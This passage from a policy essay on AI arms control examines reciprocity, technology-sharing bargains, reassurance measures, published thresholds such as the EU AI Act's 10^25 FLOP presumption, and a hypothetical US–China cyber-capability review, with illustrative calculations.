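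Restricting a technology with civilian value sacrifices more and creates more opponents. Few voters noticed when the United States gave up missile defences. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager observe that specialists handle the ingredients of nuclear technology, while billions of people will use AI every day. The history of encryption suggests that businesses resist limits on a technology when ordinary commerce depends on it. Banks and software companies were among the strongest opponents of limits on encryption exports. But civilian value can also help a narrow rule, because a business that earns its money from ordinary customers can accept a ban on designing pathogens without losing much.

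In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas competing private companies lead AI development and may give less weight to national interests. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to make its own companies comply, which the ABM Treaty never required on the same scale. But companies also publish results to attract customers, answer to courts, and employ people who can resign and talk to the press, so a democracy would find it harder to hide a large programme inside them than the Soviet Union did inside Biopreparat.

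States have a reason to hide AI systems designed for cyberattacks even if no treaty prohibits them. A cyberattack often depends on a flaw that the victim doesn't know about, so revealing the tool can destroy its value. By contrast, a country can reveal how many missiles it has without losing any. A future restriction on these AI systems would therefore not be responsible for all of the secrecy around them.

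The pace of AI may be the hardest difference to deal with. The talks that produced the ABM Treaty lasted about 30 months, during which radars and interceptors changed little. At the eight-month halving time that Salvador uses, the compute needed for a given level of AI performance would fall over 30 months by a factor of

2^(30/8) ≈ 13

so if negotiators began by discussing a cap of 10^26 FLOP, developers could reach the same performance with less than 8 × 10^24 by the time they signed. Negotiators could deal with this by agreeing on a procedure for lowering the cap, but the two governments would then have to keep agreeing after the signing ceremony.

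## Reciprocity, shared benefits and published rules as remedies

Supporters of AI restrictions can accept much of the evidence about side effects and still argue that poor design is to blame. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 fit this argument, because the company ended the secrecy by telling users when the limits applied, without removing them. The missile talks of the 1980s also fit, since a narrow inspection plan succeeded after an almost unlimited one had failed. But a better design can't remove a side effect that follows from a restriction's purpose. If Washington wants its chip rules to keep China behind, Beijing will consider them hostile however carefully Washington writes them.

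### Technology in return for restraint

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and give up nuclear weapons can get help with peaceful nuclear technology, including power stations and cancer treatment. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the non-profit Longview Philanthropy, says in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that most states are "in it for the carrots".

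Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a similar trade between two competitors in a technology race. In the model, new technology mostly benefits whoever deploys it, but everyone shares the risk. The competitor that is behind gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. No court enforces the deal, so it lasts only if both sides prefer keeping it to breaking it.

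The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but the laggard has reason to doubt the payments would last. Suppose the laggard is two years behind and stops its research. Two years later it is four years behind and no longer much of a threat, so the leader can stop paying. A laggard that expects this may refuse the money and race while it still has a chance. If the leader shares technology as it advances, the laggard stays about two years behind and can resume racing if the sharing stops.

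Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Winning is worth 100, and racing lowers the laggard's payoff by 3. Sharing the technology raises the laggard's payoff by 20 and lowers the leader's by 10.

| How far behind the laggard is | Its chance of winning | Value of racing to the laggard | Cost of a race to the leader | Result |
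|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 27 | 30 | The laggard prefers to race |
| 2 years | 15% | 12 | 15 | Both prefer the deal |
| 4 years | 5% | 2 | 5 | The leader won't share, so the laggard races |

The deal also doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly. In the example, suppose the laggard is two years behind and starts a secret programme, small enough to hide, with a 5% chance of winning. If nobody notices, it gets 20 + 5 − 3 = 22. If the leader notices and stops sharing, the laggard is left with an open race worth 12. Cheating doesn't pay if

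22 × (1 − p) + 12 × p ≤ 20

so a 20% chance of detection, p, is enough. The laggard doesn't need to know everything in the leader's laboratories either, as long as it can tell whether the promised technology arrives.

One objection to sharing is that it keeps the laggard close to the leader. If the deal collapses late, two capable rivals may be nearly level, which is the most dangerous position in the decisive races that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard holds back a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, so too much sharing could end that caution.

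The technology that the leader shares may also be dangerous in itself. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) notes that critics blame the sharing of peaceful nuclear technology for weapons programmes that would not otherwise have existed. India's first nuclear explosive supports their concern, because its plutonium came from a reactor supplied by Canada. AI makes the problem worse, because a model that helps design medicines may also help design a pathogen.

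The leader could keep more control by offering access to its models through an API rather than handing over weights or methods. But it could cut off that access at any time, as happened to foreign users of Fable 5 under the June directive, and the laggard would have gained little ability to race in the meantime. API access therefore has the same weakness as payments, and the bargain can be self-enforcing only if the leader gives up some control.

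Sharing safety technology is less risky. During the Cold War, the United States developed locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and according to Trager it shared the technology with the Soviet Union. A better lock makes an accident less likely without making the bomb more powerful. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out that the United States shared complex nuclear safety technology with Russia from 1994 to 2007 and refused to share it with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan from 1998 to 2003. He concludes that sharing depends on the features of the technology and how countries transfer it, as well as on their motives.

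AI safety research can be hard to separate from capabilities research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines three risks of cooperating on safety research: it could advance a rival's capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. For example, a method that makes models follow their developers' instructions more reliably would make them safer, but it would also make military models more useful. A test for dangerous behavior would probably be easier to share.

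### Promises not to exploit a lead

A leader could also try to reassure its rivals by promising not to use its lead against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a rival expecting such a threat might attack first, even if AI could never give the United States that much power.

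The promise doesn't have to be completely believable. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would gain that advantage first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined risk is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%. If the rival would attack at any risk above 5%, a promise that lowered the 40% to 20% would be enough to prevent an attack, because it would halve the combined risk to 3%. This invented example illustrates why Patell and Guest think a promise is more feasible when rivals are uncertain about American capabilities and intentions.

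They propose several measures that the United States could combine:

- Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American models should behave.
- Appoint officials who have a record of using force cautiously.
- Give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes that use AI, and more say over first strikes.
- Keep many AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. Americans could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.
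- Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

The ideas involving chips abroad and defensive weapons are much more speculative than the rest, and Patell and Guest doubt that the United States would accept such limits today.

The main difficulty is that a country with a decisive advantage might no longer care about the penalty for breaking its word. A fine that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer, and other states might be too weak to punish it. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't help much either. A government planning to attack later has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a war now, so it would spend just as much.

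The US government's quick reversal on the H20 chip also gives Chinese leaders reason to doubt that an American promise about AI would last. A promise written into law would be harder to reverse than one made in a speech, but a later Congress could still repeal the law.

Technical limits could make breaking the promise harder, but a rival would have trouble checking them. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests. China would therefore have to check every later copy of an American model and confirm that no secret model existed. Some reassurances could also cause alarm. Patell and Guest warn that others might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

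### Published criteria and appeals

Governments could reduce uncertainty about a restriction by publishing when it applies and giving developers a way to challenge it. The EU's AI Act does much of this. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. The developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model.

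Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and other information from the developer. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an API or by other means, including source code. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine, which it can challenge before the EU's Court of Justice.

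Outsiders learn much less from the US executive order of June 2026, because the threshold for its voluntary previews is classified. Officials can tell an American developer privately whether its model qualifies, but a foreign government can't check whether they apply the same standard to every company. Classification is useful if the threshold describes particular hacking skills, since publishing it could show attackers which skills officials fear most. A plain compute threshold wouldn't reveal that.

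Published criteria help only if uncertainty about the rule is causing the distrust. They make a government's actions easier to predict, but they may not convince others of its reasons. The United States published detailed limits for its chip controls from the start, and Beijing still accused it of trying to preserve its hegemony.

Publishing a threshold also shows developers where to stop just short of it. Nvidia did this with the slower chips it made for China after October 2022. Training thresholds could be even easier to avoid. At the eight-month halving time that Salvador uses, a developer could train with 10% less compute and make up the difference with about five weeks of algorithmic progress:

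8 × log₂(1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.2 months

A secret threshold would make it harder for developers to avoid regulation by stopping just below it, but so would a published threshold that was not the only test. The AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and it lists the criteria for doing so. A developer can predict roughly what regulators care about but can't escape regulation just by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the threshold is based directly on dangerous capabilities, the regulator may want developers to stop just short of it, provided that they don't simply hide what their models can do.

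A right of appeal would have helped Anthropic little in June, because the controls lasted only 18 days and an ordinary court case could easily have taken longer. Requiring officials to give their reasons on the first day would have helped more. The government could have kept the details of the jailbreak secret while saying publicly whether it was worried about a security flaw, foreign competition or something else. An emergency order could also expire after a few weeks unless officials justified renewing it.

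### Access in return for inspection

An international body could combine shared benefits with published rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would help countries benefit from AI and check how they regulate it. Only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips.

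Chips are a good incentive for accepting inspection because few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A country that refused inspection would therefore struggle to find another seller.

Countries that want AI but can't build frontier systems seem most likely to join an international agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests attracting them by sharing AI resources and technology, and perhaps by setting up a joint research laboratory. It also describes a scheme in which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Countries outside the scheme would experience this as being denied access to AI, even though members would see it as mutual restraint.

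Robichaud doubted in 2023 that AI needed an agency to spread its benefits, because it wasn't clear that the market was failing to do so. Events in June 2026 weaken his objection, since they showed that a government could cut off paying customers overnight. Guaranteed access is now worth more to a country like Canada. But many countries can download Chinese open-weight models without accepting inspections, which limits what an agency can demand in return for access.

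China itself would be harder to attract. It has already discouraged its companies from buying H200s, so it might not accept inspections in return for American chips. It would probably want assurance that the United States couldn't withdraw the chips later, and want the United States to accept the same inspections.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose instead that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. The two countries would attract others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could sanction those that refused to join.

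Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take

10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

or about five years, to reach the ban. They would reach the lower threshold in about 18 days, so the limit on chips works much better for enforcing the ban than the approval rule.

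This plan would require far more restraint than most governments have considered. DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times the compute the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the political will doesn't yet exist. The two countries would probably join only if each saw superintelligence as a greater threat than the other country.

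### One cyber review in two versions

To see how a rule's design changes its effects, suppose a government has 30 days before release to test whether each model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

In the national version, American officials keep the criteria and results secret, and no foreigner may use the model during the review. In the reciprocal version, the United States and China publish the same criteria, and each country reviews its own developers' models. Each also gives vetted defenders from the other country, such as the security teams of hospitals and banks, early access to the models so they can repair their own systems.

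| Effect | National version | Reciprocal version | What supports this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about the review | Outsiders can't tell what officials tested or found | Outsiders know the criteria and whether a model passed | Follows from the rules themselves |
| Secrecy about models | A developer may keep a model in-house to avoid the review | The same | Inference; no clear case so far |
| Distrust from rivals | China fears an attack with a tool its defenders can't use | Defenders can repair flaws first, which may reduce the fear | Evidence for the fear, from Reuters' reporting on Mythos; inference for the remedy |
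| Distrust from allies | Allies look for models that Washington can't cut off | Allies still depend on American models, but under known rules | Some evidence, from Carney's warning in June; inference for the remedy |
| Racing | China may hurry to build its own hacking model | Equal reviews give neither side an advantage | Inference, partly from race models |

The 30-day review itself would slow American developers only slightly. The delay is about 15% of their estimated lead of six and a half months, and they could keep training new models while they waited. The delay is therefore a weak reason to expect China to overtake the United States.

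The reciprocal version would at first apply only to American models, even though China's Kimi K3 scores close to Fable 5. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training runs are at about a fifth of the threshold. If they doubled every six months, they would reach it in about 14 months. American officials could reasonably object to this imbalance. Adding a published test of hacking ability would cover strong models that used less compute.

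Giving foreign defenders access also creates a risk of leaks. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1% chance of letting an attacker use its access. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 organisations and about 39% with 50. The US government would struggle to decide whom to trust. Giving access to a company like 360, which has government contracts, might help Chinese hackers as well as Chinese hospitals.

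The reviewers could reduce this danger by giving defenders a list of flaws in the defenders' software instead of access to the model. Defenders would then have to reveal which software they use, and perhaps show some of their code to a rival government. Reviewers could avoid this by starting with software whose code is already public and reporting the flaws to its maintainers before the model's release. OpenAI's discovery of a flaw in Brotli shows that such work can help people in every country.

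The two governments would also have to decide what to tell each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) sorts the information held by these government AI testing institutes into three groups: what they should share with a wider network, what needs careful thought, and what they should probably withhold. In the cyber review, testing methods might belong in the first group, detailed scores in the second, and working attacks in the third. Detailed scores need more care than a simple pass because they would show near-equal rivals exactly how close they were, which makes racing more tempting in the decisive races that Emery-Xu and colleagues model.

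The United States could adopt much of the reciprocal version without China's agreement. It could publish the criteria, explain its decisions to block models, and admit defenders from allied countries, all without revealing working attacks. Allies would probably notice the difference first. China would have less reason to be reassured until its own defenders received some of the same help.
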